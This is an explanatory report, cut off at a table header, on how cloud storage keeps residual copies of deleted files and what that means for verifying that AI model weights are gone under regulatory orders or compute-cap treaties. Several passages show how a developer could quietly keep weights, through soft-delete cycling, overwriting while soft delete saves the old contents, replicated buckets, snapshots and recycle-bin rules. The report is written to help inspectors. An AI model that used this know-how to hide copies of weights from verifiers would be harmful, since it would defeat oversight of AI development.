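# Residual copies of deleted data in cloud storage, and what they mean for confirming that AI model weights are gone

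## What a delete command does, and why it matters for AI model weights

Cloud storage is a service in which a company, called a provider, keeps other organisations' files on its own machines and lets them read, change and delete those files over a network. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Customers pay above all for their data not to be lost, so providers keep several copies of everything, in different buildings and for different lengths of time. A delete command starts the removal of those copies, but some can last for months afterwards. A residual copy is any copy that someone could still recover after the owner has asked for deletion.

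Residual copies of deleted files are usually a privacy concern. They raise a different concern when the file holds the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer (the company or state body that trained the model) may store them with a cloud provider or on its own machines. It also saves checkpoints during training, which usually contain the model's weights at that point and whatever else is needed to resume. If the developer announces that a model is gone, an inspector, such as an auditor, a regulator or another state, may want to confirm it. How far the inspector can do so depends on what happened to the file after someone gave the delete command.

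### One file, from upload to deletion

A weight file of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) is a realistic example. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, at around 1 TB. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is somewhat larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 TB of weights (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Files of this size are ordinary for a large cloud provider. S3, the main storage service of AWS, used to accept single files of up to 5 TB, and AWS raised that limit to 50 TB in 2025 (*Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB*). The whole model can therefore be stored as one file with one name.

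The developer uploads the file to a bucket, a named container in S3, which then copies the file automatically. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, the standard kinds of storage keep each file redundantly on multiple devices in at least three "Availability Zones", groups of data centres with their own power and networking. The zones are many kilometres apart but within 100 km of each other, and all belong to one region, the provider's group of data centres in a geographic area. These live copies are called replicas. To save space, some storage systems use erasure coding, which splits the data into fragments and adds parity fragments so that some of the fragments are enough to rebuild the whole. S3 also checks stored data for damage and restores lost redundancy automatically. These protections against loss can also make it harder to remove a file completely. AWS designs S3 for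 99.999999999% durability a year, which works out at an average of one lost file every ten thousand years for a customer with ten million files.

Other copies exist because the developer chose to make them. If versioning is on, S3 keeps every earlier version of a file when a new one replaces it. If replication is on, S3 copies files to other buckets, which may be in another account or region. The developer may take snapshots, which record the state of a disk or storage system at one moment so that it can be restored later. The developer may also set a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting the data before a given date.

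Deleted data can also remain in backups, which are separate copies kept for a fixed time in case of a disaster or an error. Google Cloud (2024) describes backup systems that take full and incremental snapshots, in daily, weekly and monthly cycles, of the production servers that customers' software reads from and writes to. A customer's file typically sits inside a large snapshot with other data. Google lets the whole snapshot expire on schedule, so a file deleted from the production servers remains in the backups until the snapshots containing it expire.

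Finally, drives fail or the provider replaces them with better ones, and a drive removed from its rack still holds whatever data was on it.

When the developer deletes the file, the result depends on the bucket's versioning setting. According to AWS's reference page for the command, *DeleteObject*, a plain delete permanently removes the file from a bucket without versioning. In a bucket with versioning, a plain delete removes no data. S3 adds a "delete marker" as the current version, which hides the file. The full terabyte is still stored, and anyone with the right permission can restore it by deleting the marker. To remove the data, the developer has to send a delete request that names the exact version. If the bucket's owner has suspended versioning, a plain delete removes at most the one version that has no ID of its own, and every version with an ID stays.

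S3 returns the same status code, HTTP 204, whether a successful delete request destroyed the file or covered it with a marker. The full response can include a flag and an ID that reveal the marker, so someone with the complete records could tell the two cases apart. For one special class of bucket, a delete request that depends on the file's modification time returns 204 even if the file doesn't exist.

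This behavior is intentional. AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* lists versioning first among the practices to consider before deleting anything, and recommends replication partly because a copy then survives an accidental deletion. Some owners also require a code from a separate device for permanent deletion, but an ordinary delete command still works without the code and still only hides the file. An ordinary delete command therefore does less in a developer's account that follows this advice closely.

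### Four things that "delete" can mean

The delete marker is an example of soft delete, which hides data from normal use but allows it to be restored for a set period. In S3, the owner sets the period, and without a rule to end it, the hidden version stays. Soft delete does not remove a model until the period runs out.

Logical deletion goes further by removing the records or keys that make the data reachable. The customer can no longer retrieve the file through the ordinary service, but the bits may still be on the drive. A background process called garbage collection later finds data that no record refers to and frees its space for reuse.

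Deleted data is overwritten when the system writes new data to the same space. This tends to happen some time after deletion, mostly because of the work involved. Google's Bigtable database, for example, stores entries in very large tables. To overwrite a deleted entry, Google also has to rewrite the undeleted data around it, so it does this in scheduled rounds. In most of its storage, computing and database products, Google Cloud marks the space held by deleted copies as available and overwrites it over time.

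Cryptographic erasure makes an encrypted file unreadable by destroying its key, while leaving the encrypted data in place. Google uses this method in Cloud Storage, its counterpart to S3. Destroying the key disables every copy encrypted under it, including copies in backups that won't expire for months. Because the key is a few dozen bytes rather than a terabyte, it is much easier to destroy than the file, but also much easier to keep a spare copy of. The method also doesn't affect copies that weren't encrypted under that key. Chips normally need a model's weights in readable form to run it, so a developer that has used its model has had unencrypted weights in memory at some point and could have saved them elsewhere.

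Media sanitization means overwriting, purging or destroying a drive or tape that leaves service so that nobody can read anything from it. Google overwrites a retired drive with zeros and checks the result, and it crushes or shreds a drive that it cannot erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current US guideline, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A drive that a buyer of second-hand hardware cannot read may still be readable in a state laboratory, so "sanitized" means little unless one knows who might try to read the drive.

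Model weights also differ from ordinary customer data in who might try to recover them. Deletion procedures mostly assume that the owner wants the data gone and that the danger comes from someone else, such as a thief or a curious technician. An inspector has to consider that the owner may want to keep it. Barnett makes the same point about extracting weights from secure hardware, which would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider. Soft delete offers no protection against an unwilling owner, because the owner can undo it.

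### Why anyone would need to confirm a deletion

Regulators have been ordering companies to delete models for some years. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the practice to a 2019 order by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The order covered algorithms derived even in part from unlawfully obtained data, and similar orders followed regularly. The practice may now be fading. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports on a 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group that required no deletion of data. Even so, Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that had received about three million OkCupid photos in 2014, announced that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026)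 reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026. Such a certificate is the company's own word, which may be enough in a privacy case when nobody has accused that company of wrongdoing.

It would hardly be enough between rival states, and an international cap on training compute could put them in that position. Such a cap limits the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that may be used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the strict caps among them range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Models above many of these caps already exist. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 as of April 2025. An agreement has to either let such models remain (grandfathering)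 or require their owners to remove them (rollback). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) choose grandfathering in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP but allow people to go on using existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which exceed that limit by a factor of four or five. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the training clause of a draft treaty, also restricts training runs and has no rule for weights already in storage. Its notes mention a precedent for rollback, the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the ships that its parties had to scrap.

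Deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a battleship, because a developer, unlike a navy, could have kept a duplicate that is as useful as the original. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each have 1.28 TB in total, so our one-terabyte file would just about fit. Whoever kept a copy could skip the training that the cap forbids and run the model on unmonitored hardware.

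Rollback also cannot cover weights that a developer has published, as DeepSeek did with R1, because copies are on an unknown number of other people's machines and the developer has no way to delete them. Confirming deletion is therefore only relevant for weights that the developer has kept private.

### Three claims in one announcement

"We have deleted the model" could mean any of the following.

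1. The storage system carried out the delete command.
2. Every copy held by that provider has expired.
3. No copy exists anywhere.

People slide from one of these to the next without noticing, and the evidence does not slide with them.

Suppose the developer produces a log showing that S3 accepted the command on a certain day. If the log is genuine and names the exact version, it is good evidence that the command ran. But on that day the provider may still hold replicas awaiting garbage collection and backups made the week before. There may also be a replicated copy under another account, to which the command did not apply. Google allows about six months for deleted data to leave all its systems. A recoverable copy could therefore exist for half a year after a genuine log entry, and a replicated copy could exist for as long as someone keeps paying to store it. The log also identifies the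 file only by name, so the inspector would have to establish before the deletion that the file called "weights" contained the weights and not a terabyte of noise.

If the provider confirms, after enough months, that every copy on its systems has expired, that is a stronger and more useful statement, since the provider knows its own backup cycles and the developer may not. But it covers only that company's machines. The developer could have downloaded the file a year earlier or kept a second set of weights with another provider. Training alone normally leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints. Inspection can add more, because Article IV of the draft treaty would require a state to hand over checkpoints of certain permitted training runs at the inspecting agency's request.

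Knowing which model a developer is running also does little to confirm that earlier weights are gone. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method by which the holder of a model can prove, without revealing the weights, that it has altered the model as instructed to make it forget particular training data. Later predictions must come from the altered version. The method expressly excludes physical deletion of the earlier weights, so a developer could pass every such check and still have the old file.

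Unlike the other two claims, the claim that no copy exists anywhere is also harder to confirm than to refute. Finding one surviving copy refutes it, while a search that finds nothing gives it some support, depending on how many of the possible locations could be searched. A file that fits on a single drive could be in a great many places. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, and this claim is a far bigger reason for that than the claim about the command.

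## How deletion passes through live replicas and storage drives

A delete command first affects the replicas. It begins as a logical deletion, in which the storage system removes the index entry that records where the file's data is stored. How long the data then stays on the drives depends on the system's design, which most customers never see. Amazon published part of its design in 2021 and Microsoft published part of its own in 2012, but both may have changed a good deal since.

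### How a storage node writes and deletes data

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, a program for the machines ("storage nodes") that hold S3's data on their disks. In October 2021, ShardStore held hundreds of petabytes of customer data (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and AWS was still rolling it out alongside older software.

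S3 stores a customer's file as pieces called shards and puts copies of each shard on several nodes. A separate metadata system keeps track of which shards make up which file. A node that receives a shard makes three writes:

1. It stores the shard as one or more chunks in an extent, which is a continuous stretch of the disk. A typical disk has tens of thousands of extents.
2. It adds an index entry that links the shard's identifier to the positions of its chunks.
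3. It updates the index's own metadata, so that it can find the new entry.

The node can write to an extent only at the end of the existing data, which a "write pointer" tracks. It therefore cannot overwrite a deleted shard in place. It removes the shard's index entry, but the chunks stay in the extent as a hole.

Garbage collection runs later as a background task. It picks an extent and looks up each of its chunks in the index. It copies the chunks that still have an index entry into another extent and skips the rest. After going through the whole extent, it moves the write pointer back to the beginning. ShardStore does not read beyond the write pointer, so the old data is now unreadable through ShardStore, but it stays on the disk until new data gradually overwrites it. How long this takes depends on when the background task picks that extent and how soon the node needs the space.

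Garbage collection also leaves behind copies of data that nobody has deleted. When it moves a live chunk, the original stays in the old extent until something overwrites it. A weight file stored for a year could have left several such remnants, and a delete command doesn't affect them because the index no longer points to them. The index is stored on the disk in the same kind of chunks, so old parts of it can survive too, and these would help someone locate a deleted file's data. A crash can lose a node's most recent changes. If one of those was a deletion, the shard would reappear in that node's index and S3 would have to delete it again.

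AWS tests ShardStore thoroughly, but these tests don't check whether deleted data has been overwritten. Its engineers run random sequences of operations and compare the results with those of a much simpler program that should behave the same way. This and related checks kept 16 faults out of the production system. For the index, the simpler program is an ordinary table of names and values, so a deletion passes if the shard has disappeared from the table, regardless of what remains on the disk.

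Google Cloud describes a similar process, in which deleted data generally takes about two months to leave the active systems, long enough for two major rounds of garbage collection. Google also moves customer data automatically between systems and facilities when hardware or network conditions change, so a file may have left remnants in places it was moved from before the customer deleted it. The description is dated May 2024, but Google Cloud (2018) had already published nearly the same text as a white paper.

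### Three copies become sixteen fragments

*Erasure Coding in Windows Azure Storage*, published by Huang, Simitci and colleagues in June 2012, explains how Microsoft reduced the cost of keeping several full copies of data. Azure first writes incoming data in full to three machines. When a unit of data reaches its maximum size, between 1 and 3 GB, Azure seals it against further changes. A background process then cuts the sealed unit into 12 data fragments, computes 4 parity fragments from them, and places each of the 16 in a different rack. It then schedules the three full copies for deletion. This reduces the storage used from 3 times the size of the original data to 1.33 times.

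By the time a customer asks Azure to delete a large file, Azure has therefore normally deleted three full copies of it already. Remnants of those copies may still be on the drives that held them. New data has probably replaced them after a year or two, but perhaps not after a week. Sealing also delays the removal of a single file, because a sealed unit can contain several files and Azure cannot remove just one. To recover the space, it has to copy the live data elsewhere or wait until nobody needs anything in the unit.

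The data fragments are plain slices of the original, so Azure can read part of a file directly from the machine that holds it. If that machine is down or overloaded, another one rebuilds the slice from other fragments and keeps it in memory for later reads, which temporarily creates another copy.

The number of fragments needed for a rebuild depends on the code. With a standard Reed-Solomon code of 12 data and 4 parity fragments, any 12 of the 16 are enough. Microsoft designed its own code for Azure, which divides the 12 data fragments into two groups of six and computes one parity fragment for each group and two for all the data together. Azure can then rebuild a single lost data fragment from six others instead of twelve, which makes reading faster, but some sets of 12 fragments are not enough to rebuild the data. Four losses make the unit unrecoverable if they leave one group and its parity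 fragment untouched, because that parity fragment can't be used to rebuild the lost fragments. This happens in 252 of the 1,820 ways to lose four fragments out of 16. In the other 1,568 (86%), the whole unit is still recoverable.

### A terabyte in 32,000 fragments

Suppose a provider cuts the one-terabyte weight file into 1,000 chunks of 1 GB. It stores each chunk as 12 data and 4 parity fragments under a Reed-Solomon code, and does the same in a second region. The example is hypothetical, but its numbers are close to Azure's in 2012.

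- Size of one fragment: 1 GB ÷ 12 ≈ 83.3 MB
- Number of fragments: 1,000 × 16 × 2 = 32,000
- Total stored: 32,000 × 83.3 MB ≈ 2.67 TB

Rebuilding the file takes 12,000 of these fragments, 12 different ones for each chunk. If both regions split the file the same way, they hold the same 16 fragments of every chunk. A chunk then becomes unrecoverable only when at least five of its fragments are missing from both regions.

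This makes the file hard to erase by gradual overwriting. If the provider has removed the index entries and new data overwrites the fragments at random, someone with access to the remaining fragments could still rebuild about 998 of the 1,000 chunks after a quarter of the fragments are gone, about 630 after half, and about 12 after three quarters. Even then, roughly 44% of the data fragments still exist in at least one region, and each is readable on its own. These figures are only a guide, because real garbage collection works through one extent at a time and is less random.

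The complete file therefore becomes unrecoverable long before most of its contents do. A few missing pieces may ruin a contract or a database, but they may not ruin model weights. Repairing a model that has lost 0.2% of its weights is probably far cheaper than training a new one, though this would depend on where the gaps fall.

A single fragment is much less dangerous. Without encryption, a data fragment contains 83 MB of consecutive weights. At two bytes per weight, that is about 42 million of the model's 500 billion weights, which is too few to run the model but could be enough to identify it. An inspector with a reference copy of the weights could match the fragment against it and show that the drive had once held part of that model. A parity fragment looks like noise because it mixes bytes from all 12 data fragments, but it is not encrypted. Anyone who has it and 11 other fragments of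 the same chunk can reconstruct the missing data.

Encrypted fragments are useless to anyone who lacks the key, even someone who has all 32,000. Google encrypts all customer data it stores and lets customers supply their own keys. A developer that supplied its own key may still have a copy.

Before the deleted data is overwritten, the customer could not recover the file through the ordinary service, and a thief who stole one drive would get scattered fragments of different chunks, probably encrypted. The provider's engineers have a better chance because they can read the disks directly and might find old parts of the index. To rebuild the file, perhaps on a state's order, they would still need the key and would have to collect 12,000 fragments from many drives before new data overwrote them.

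A developer that runs its own storage could recover deleted weights most easily, because it has the index, the disks and the keys, and could switch off garbage collection before giving the delete command. But a developer that wanted to cheat would have little reason to do this, since it could copy the file to a spare drive beforehand. Fragments that haven't been overwritten are a more realistic risk when the developer deleted the model honestly and somebody else wants it, or when the developer later regrets the deletion.

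### Deletions that S3 does not pass on

So far the example has assumed that deletion removes the index entries in both regions, which is true if the provider's system treats the two copies as one file. S3's cross-region replication instead creates a separate file in a separate bucket, and most deletions in the source bucket don't affect it. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* gives the following rules, as of July 2026.

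| Deletion in the source bucket | Effect on the original | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain delete, current rule format | A delete marker hides it | None by default; if the owner has turned on marker replication, a marker hides the copy too |
| Plain delete, older "V1" rule format | A delete marker hides it | A marker hides the copy too |
| Delete request that names a version | S3 deletes that version | None |
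| Automatic expiry under a lifecycle rule | S3 hides or deletes it, depending on the rule | None |

Under these rules, replicating a deletion at most hides the copy in the destination bucket behind a marker, without destroying any data. AWS explains that this protects customers from malicious deletions, since an attacker who wipes one bucket leaves the other intact. Likewise, if a developer who has promised to delete a model wipes only the source bucket, the copy in the destination bucket survives.

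In the example, suppose S3 replication made the copy in the second region, and the developer deletes the exact version in the first. The 16,000 fragments in the first region no longer have an index entry. The 16,000 fragments in the second region are still indexed and form a complete file, which anyone with permission can download. The developer has to delete that copy with a separate command.

The effect of a plain delete also depends on the age of the replication rule. In January 2017, AWS replicated delete markers automatically. AWS's *Amazon S3 Replication adds support for replicating delete markers* (2020) announced the option to replicate them or not, but rules in the older format still behave the older way. AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets* lists further exceptions. Rules that select files by tag cannot replicate markers at all, and where marker replication is available,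 AWS's 15-minute guarantee for replicating files does not cover it.

To find every copy of the weights, an inspector would need the history of the replication settings as well as the current ones. Suppose the developer once replicated its weights to bucket B and later changed the rule to point to bucket C. S3 does not copy the old files again, and they stay in B, which is no longer in the rule. A separate batch job may also have copied them from B to another bucket. If bucket B applies a retention lock by default, the copy there can be locked even though the original never was.

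### Hard disks and flash drives

When storage software writes new data over old data, whether the old data is actually erased depends on the type of drive. A magnetic hard disk, the type ShardStore's nodes used in 2021, normally writes new data for a given address to the same physical spot. Overwriting seems to be reliable on these disks, except in damaged areas that the disk has stopped using. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, knew of no public demonstration of anyone recovering data in bulk from an overwritten hard disk.

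Solid-state drives (SSDs) cannot overwrite data in place. Their flash chips write in small pages but erase only in blocks, which typically contain 64 to 256 pages. When the computer overwrites an address, the drive writes the new data to a fresh page and updates an internal map. The old page keeps its contents until the drive runs garbage collection. The old version of a fragment can therefore remain in the chips after the storage software has recorded it as overwritten.

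In 2011 Wei and colleagues tested how much data survives erasure on flash drives. They filled the drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasing method, took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The device they built to read the chips cost $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200. In a first check they put 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some files.

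The researchers then tried the erase command built into many drives. Eight of the 12 drives tested reported supporting it. One of these encrypted its data, so they could not tell whether the command had worked. Four of the other seven erased themselves reliably. Two did so only if their internal software had recently restarted, and otherwise reported that the erase had failed. The last one reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system.

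Overwriting the whole drive twice was enough to erase the data in most cases, but on one drive about 1% of the data (1 GB) survived twenty passes. Strong magnetic fields, which ruin hard disks, left the data intact on all seven flash chips tested.

Wei and colleagues tried to erase single 1 GB files from SSDs using 13 published procedures, including several government standards, and every attempt failed. They report that between 4% and 75% of the contents remained, although some runs left as little as 0.01%. They also deleted files on one SSD and overwrote the free space 100 times, but between 79% and 87% of the deleted data remained.

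These drives are now more than fifteen years old, so the results are not failure rates for current hardware. None of the 12 supported a newer command, then still a draft, that erases every block containing user data, even blocks the computer cannot address. The standard methods now include commands of this kind. Many manufacturers also sell self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store and so allow cryptographic erasure.

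Checking is still difficult. In their July 2025 draft of the US guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that anyone who uses a built-in sanitize command has to trust the manufacturer to have implemented it properly. Encryption makes independent checks harder, because the data on a self-encrypting drive's chips looks random whether or not the key still exists. Wei and colleagues mention a way round this called SAFE, in which the drive destroys its key, erases every block, and then stops in a state that lets someone take it apart and inspect the chips. The extra time this takes would be worthwhile for an inspector who distrusts the drive's owner.

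### The current standards, and why they stop at a shared drive

NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2 and IEEE 2883 now set the rules for sanitizing drives in the United States. The final version of the NIST guideline, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, appeared on 26 September 2025 and replaced a version from 2014. It deals mainly with how an organisation should run a sanitization programme. It keeps detailed advice on cryptographic erasure, but for other techniques it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or to specifications from the National Security Agency or the organisation itself.

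According to SNIA (2023), a storage industry trade association, the August 2022 standard IEEE 2883 was meant to fix the lack of mandatory requirements in some earlier standards, which made claims of compliance meaningless. It defines three methods for removing data. After "clear", nobody can read the user data from the device. After "purge", nobody can recover it even by taking the device apart and reading the media at a low level. After "destruct", nobody can recover anything from the remains. The standard also covers verifying the result, either in full or by sampling. Clearing a drive that held model weights would not be enough if a state laboratory tried to recover them.

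Providers' published procedures do not always match the newest advice. Google's page still refers to the 2014 version of the NIST guideline. Shredding is one of Google's methods for drives it cannot erase, but the 2025 draft recommends avoiding it for all but the least sensitive data, because it may become ineffective as drives store data more densely. One 83 MB fragment takes up about 1/240,000 of a 20 TB drive, so a small piece of a shredded disk could in principle hold several fragments. Google encrypts its disks, which reduces the risk considerably, and it may have changed its procedures since 2024.

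All of these methods sanitize the entire drive, including its caches, as SNIA explains. A drive in a large cloud holds data from many customers, so the provider cannot purge it for one of them without destroying everyone else's data or moving it first. If the 32,000 fragments were spread over 5,000 drives of 20 terabytes each, the provider would have to move up to 100 petabytes of other data to purge 2.67 terabytes. It would also lose the use of those drives in the meantime, and no ordinary customer could pay for that.

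An alternative would be to erase only the customer's own fragments. Wei and colleagues designed a method for flash called scrubbing, in which the drive turns every remaining 1 on a page into a 0. This caused no errors elsewhere on chips that store one bit per cell, but on chips that store more, scrubbing a page always corrupted one other page, and on several chip types it also caused errors in the rest of the block. The researchers tested the complete system only in simulation, and using it would require manufacturers to change the software inside their drives.

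The 2025 draft concludes that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for cloud storage, since the data's owner has no direct access to the drives. SNIA (2024) listed more specific guidance for cloud and virtual storage, IEEE 2883.2, as planned. A later SNIA list, which includes a related standard published in 2025, still has it under development.

A developer could avoid the shared-drive problem by keeping its weights on drives that it owns or rents for its exclusive use. An inspector could then watch the developer purge or destroy those drives. The inspector would still need a reliable list of every drive that had ever held the weights, including any that failed and were taken off-site years earlier.

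## Old versions, soft delete, snapshots and retention locks

Unlike the replicas and fragments that providers make without asking the customer, old versions, soft-deleted files and snapshots depend on settings in the customer's account, some of which are on by default. These copies should worry an inspector more than fragments awaiting garbage collection, because each one is complete and the ordinary service can restore it. They are also easier to find, since anyone with the right permissions can list them.

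### Old versions in S3

Versioning is off in a new S3 bucket. Once a developer turns it on, they can suspend it but cannot return the bucket to its original state. The setting applies to every file in the bucket, and S3 stores each version as a complete file rather than a list of changes. A developer that saved a one-terabyte checkpoint under the same name every day for 30 days would store 30 TB.

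A file under a delete marker is easy to overlook. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, a request for it returns "404 Not Found", as it would for a missing file, but with an extra header that reveals the marker. An ordinary listing of the bucket omits the file. Only a separate request for all versions shows the marker and the data beneath it, so an inspector using AWS's website has to select "Show versions".

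Old versions don't expire by default. The developer can remove them one at a time by ID or set a lifecycle rule, which deletes files automatically after a given period. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes two lifecycle actions with confusingly similar names. "Expiration" hides the current version behind a delete marker but keeps the data. "NoncurrentVersionExpiration" permanently removes old versions. If a developer sets only the first, the bucket will appear to empty on schedule, but the developer will keep paying to store all the data. AWS can send different notifications for the two outcomes, which would help an inspector if the developer had turned them on beforehand.

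Alibaba Cloud's *Delete marker* describes nearly the same system, so these problems also apply to developers that store their weights with that Chinese provider.

### Soft delete in Google Cloud and Azure

Google's Cloud Storage has a soft delete feature that keeps deleted files for seven days by default. Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, explain that Google turned it on for all existing buckets as well as new ones, because accidental deletions are common and much of the data is critical to customers' businesses. A developer that set up its buckets years earlier may therefore have soft delete without having asked for it. The developer can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or turn the feature off.

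During the soft-delete retention period, nobody can read or change a deleted file. Google Cloud only allows listing it, which requires a special option, or restoring it. The customer cannot remove it early, either by hand or with a lifecycle rule. Changes to the soft-delete setting apply only to files deleted afterwards. If a developer turns soft delete off, waits the 30 seconds that the change may need, and then deletes the weights, no soft-deleted copy remains. If it deletes the weights before turning soft delete off, a copy remains until the original period ends. An inspector who arrives the next day will find soft delete turned off in both cases, and would have to list the soft-deleted files to learn which happened first.

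Restoring a soft-deleted file creates a new live copy, while the soft-deleted copy remains until its retention period ends. Deleting the new copy starts another full period. A developer that wanted to keep a model could restore and delete it once a week, and the file would be in the deleted state almost all the time. This would be cheap. At the $0.02 per gigabyte per month in Noer and Roth's example, a soft-deleted terabyte costs about $4.60 for seven days and $59 for 90.

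If versioning is on as well, deletion takes two commands. The first turns the live file into an old version, and the second deletes that version, which puts it into soft delete.

Azure customers can set soft delete to last between 1 and 365 days. Microsoft turns it on by default for storage accounts created through the Azure website, but not for those created with its command-line tools. Large developers probably create most of their accounts with scripts, so soft delete may be off unless the script turns it on. Azure stores files in "containers", its equivalent of buckets, which have their own soft delete setting. Microsoft's *Azure Blob storage* (2021) lists seven days as the default for that setting in accounts created through the website.

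Soft delete also defeats the old hard-disk practice of overwriting a file with zeros before deleting it. If soft delete is on and versioning is off, Azure saves the previous contents as a hidden, soft-deleted snapshot whenever someone overwrites a file, and it does not log the snapshot's creation. A developer could overwrite its weights in good faith, show the inspector a file full of zeros, and still have the whole model for up to a year. With versioning on, the previous contents become an old version and stay until someone deletes them. Google's soft delete also covers overwritten files.

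In Azure, deleting a soft-deleted file again does not make it expire sooner. In accounts without versioning, however, if the customer uploads a new file with the same name but a different storage type, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data for that name.

### Snapshots, with a worked example

Weights in use are often stored on a disk attached to the machines that run the model. Amazon Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides such disks in virtual form, and customers can take snapshots of them by hand or on a schedule. A snapshot remains until a person or a schedule deletes it, even if the disk is deleted first.

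The first snapshot of a disk contains all the data on it. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work*, each later one stores only the blocks that have changed since the previous snapshot and refers to earlier snapshots for the rest. When the customer deletes a snapshot, AWS removes only the data that no other snapshot refers to.

For example, a developer with a full 1,000 GB disk takes snapshot A, changes 100 GB, takes snapshot B, changes 50 GB in other blocks, and takes snapshot C. It then deletes the disk and snapshots A and B.

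| Step | Change in snapshot storage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | +1,000 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Take B | +100 GB | 1,100 GB |
| Take C | +50 GB | 1,150 GB |
| Delete the disk | 0 | 1,150 GB |
| Delete A | −100 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Delete B | −50 GB | 1,000 GB |

Deleting A frees the old contents of the 100 GB that changed before B. The old contents of the other 50 GB also came from A, but B still uses them, so AWS keeps them until B is deleted too. The remaining 1,000 GB is the entire disk as it stood when the developer took C. Of that, 850 GB has not changed since A, 100 GB was first stored for B and 50 GB was first stored for C. Three deletions have freed 150 GB, and C can still restore the entire disk. If the developer had deleted B before A, deleting B would have freed nothing.

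Finished weights rarely change, so they would probably be in the 850 GB that all three snapshots share. Removing them means deleting every snapshot that refers to those blocks. Some of these may be snapshots of a different disk, because if the developer creates a second disk from snapshot A under the same account and encryption key, the second disk's snapshots also refer to A's data.

Even snapshot C, taken after the developer deleted the weight file, may contain the weights. Deleting a file from a disk is usually only a logical deletion, which changes the file system's records but leaves the data in place. C would store the changed records and still refer to the blocks that hold the weights. Someone who restored C would not see the weight file in its folder, but recovery software might well find it.

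An ordinary delete command also does not work on some snapshots. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* explains that the customer has to deregister any machine image (a template for starting new servers) that uses the snapshot before deleting it, and has to use AWS Backup to delete a snapshot which that service manages. If the customer moves a snapshot to the cheaper archive tier, AWS converts it into a full copy that no longer depends on any other snapshot, so archiving B in the example would create another 1,000 GB of stored data.

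### Recycle bins for snapshots

A deleted EBS snapshot goes to AWS's Recycle Bin only if it matches a retention rule the customer has created, either for all snapshots in a region or for those with a certain tag. Otherwise the deletion is final. According to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, a rule can keep snapshots for 1 to 365 days and disks for 1 to 7 days. The owner can view or restore what is in the bin.

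The owner cannot empty the Recycle Bin. AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* says that a snapshot leaves the bin only when its retention period ends or somebody restores it, and that if several rules match, the longest period applies. Changing a rule does not affect snapshots already in the bin. The bin also catches snapshots that AWS Backup deletes on schedule, so a developer with a 35-day backup schedule and a 365-day rule keeps each of those snapshots for 400 days. If someone restores one of them, AWS Backup no longer manages it, and it stays until someone deletes it by hand.

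The customer can lock a rule that covers a whole region, after which nobody can change or remove it immediately. AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule to prevent it from being updated* specifies a delay of 7 to 30 days between unlocking a rule and changing it. Suppose a developer has a locked 365-day rule with a 30-day delay and must remove its weights. If it deletes the snapshots immediately, they stay in the bin for a year. It would be better to unlock the rule, wait 30 days, remove the rule and only then delete the snapshots. An inspector who saw no deletions in the first month might reasonably suspect stalling.

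AWS issues a disk's deletion event when the disk leaves the bin, not when it enters, so an inspector can use the event as evidence that the owner can no longer restore the disk.

### Copies shared with other accounts

A developer can share a snapshot with other AWS accounts, perhaps those of a subsidiary or a contractor. AWS also allows public sharing, but only of unencrypted snapshots. When the developer deletes a shared snapshot, everyone else loses access to it.

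By then a recipient may have made its own copy. AWS's *Use Amazon EBS snapshots that are shared with you* tells recipients of an encrypted snapshot to copy it into their account and encrypt the copy with their own key. That copy belongs to the recipient, so the developer cannot delete it, and destroying the developer's key does not make it unreadable. The recipient can also copy it to another region or account.

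The developer's activity log records each time someone copies the shared snapshot or creates a disk from it, so an inspector can see which accounts to ask about. The recipient's later actions on its copy take place in the recipient's account, so the inspector would also need access to that account's log. A recipient outside the agreement has no obvious reason to provide it.

### Locks that prevent deletion

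Someone with the right permissions can eventually remove any of the copies described so far. A retention lock can block removal for years, even for that person. Regulated businesses use locks partly because US financial rules require firms to keep certain records in a form that nobody can alter. AWS and Microsoft had a consultancy, Cohasset Associates, assess their locks against those rules.

The main locks differ in who can end them early. The "root user" in the table is the login with full control of an AWS account.

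| Lock | Longest period | Who can end it early |
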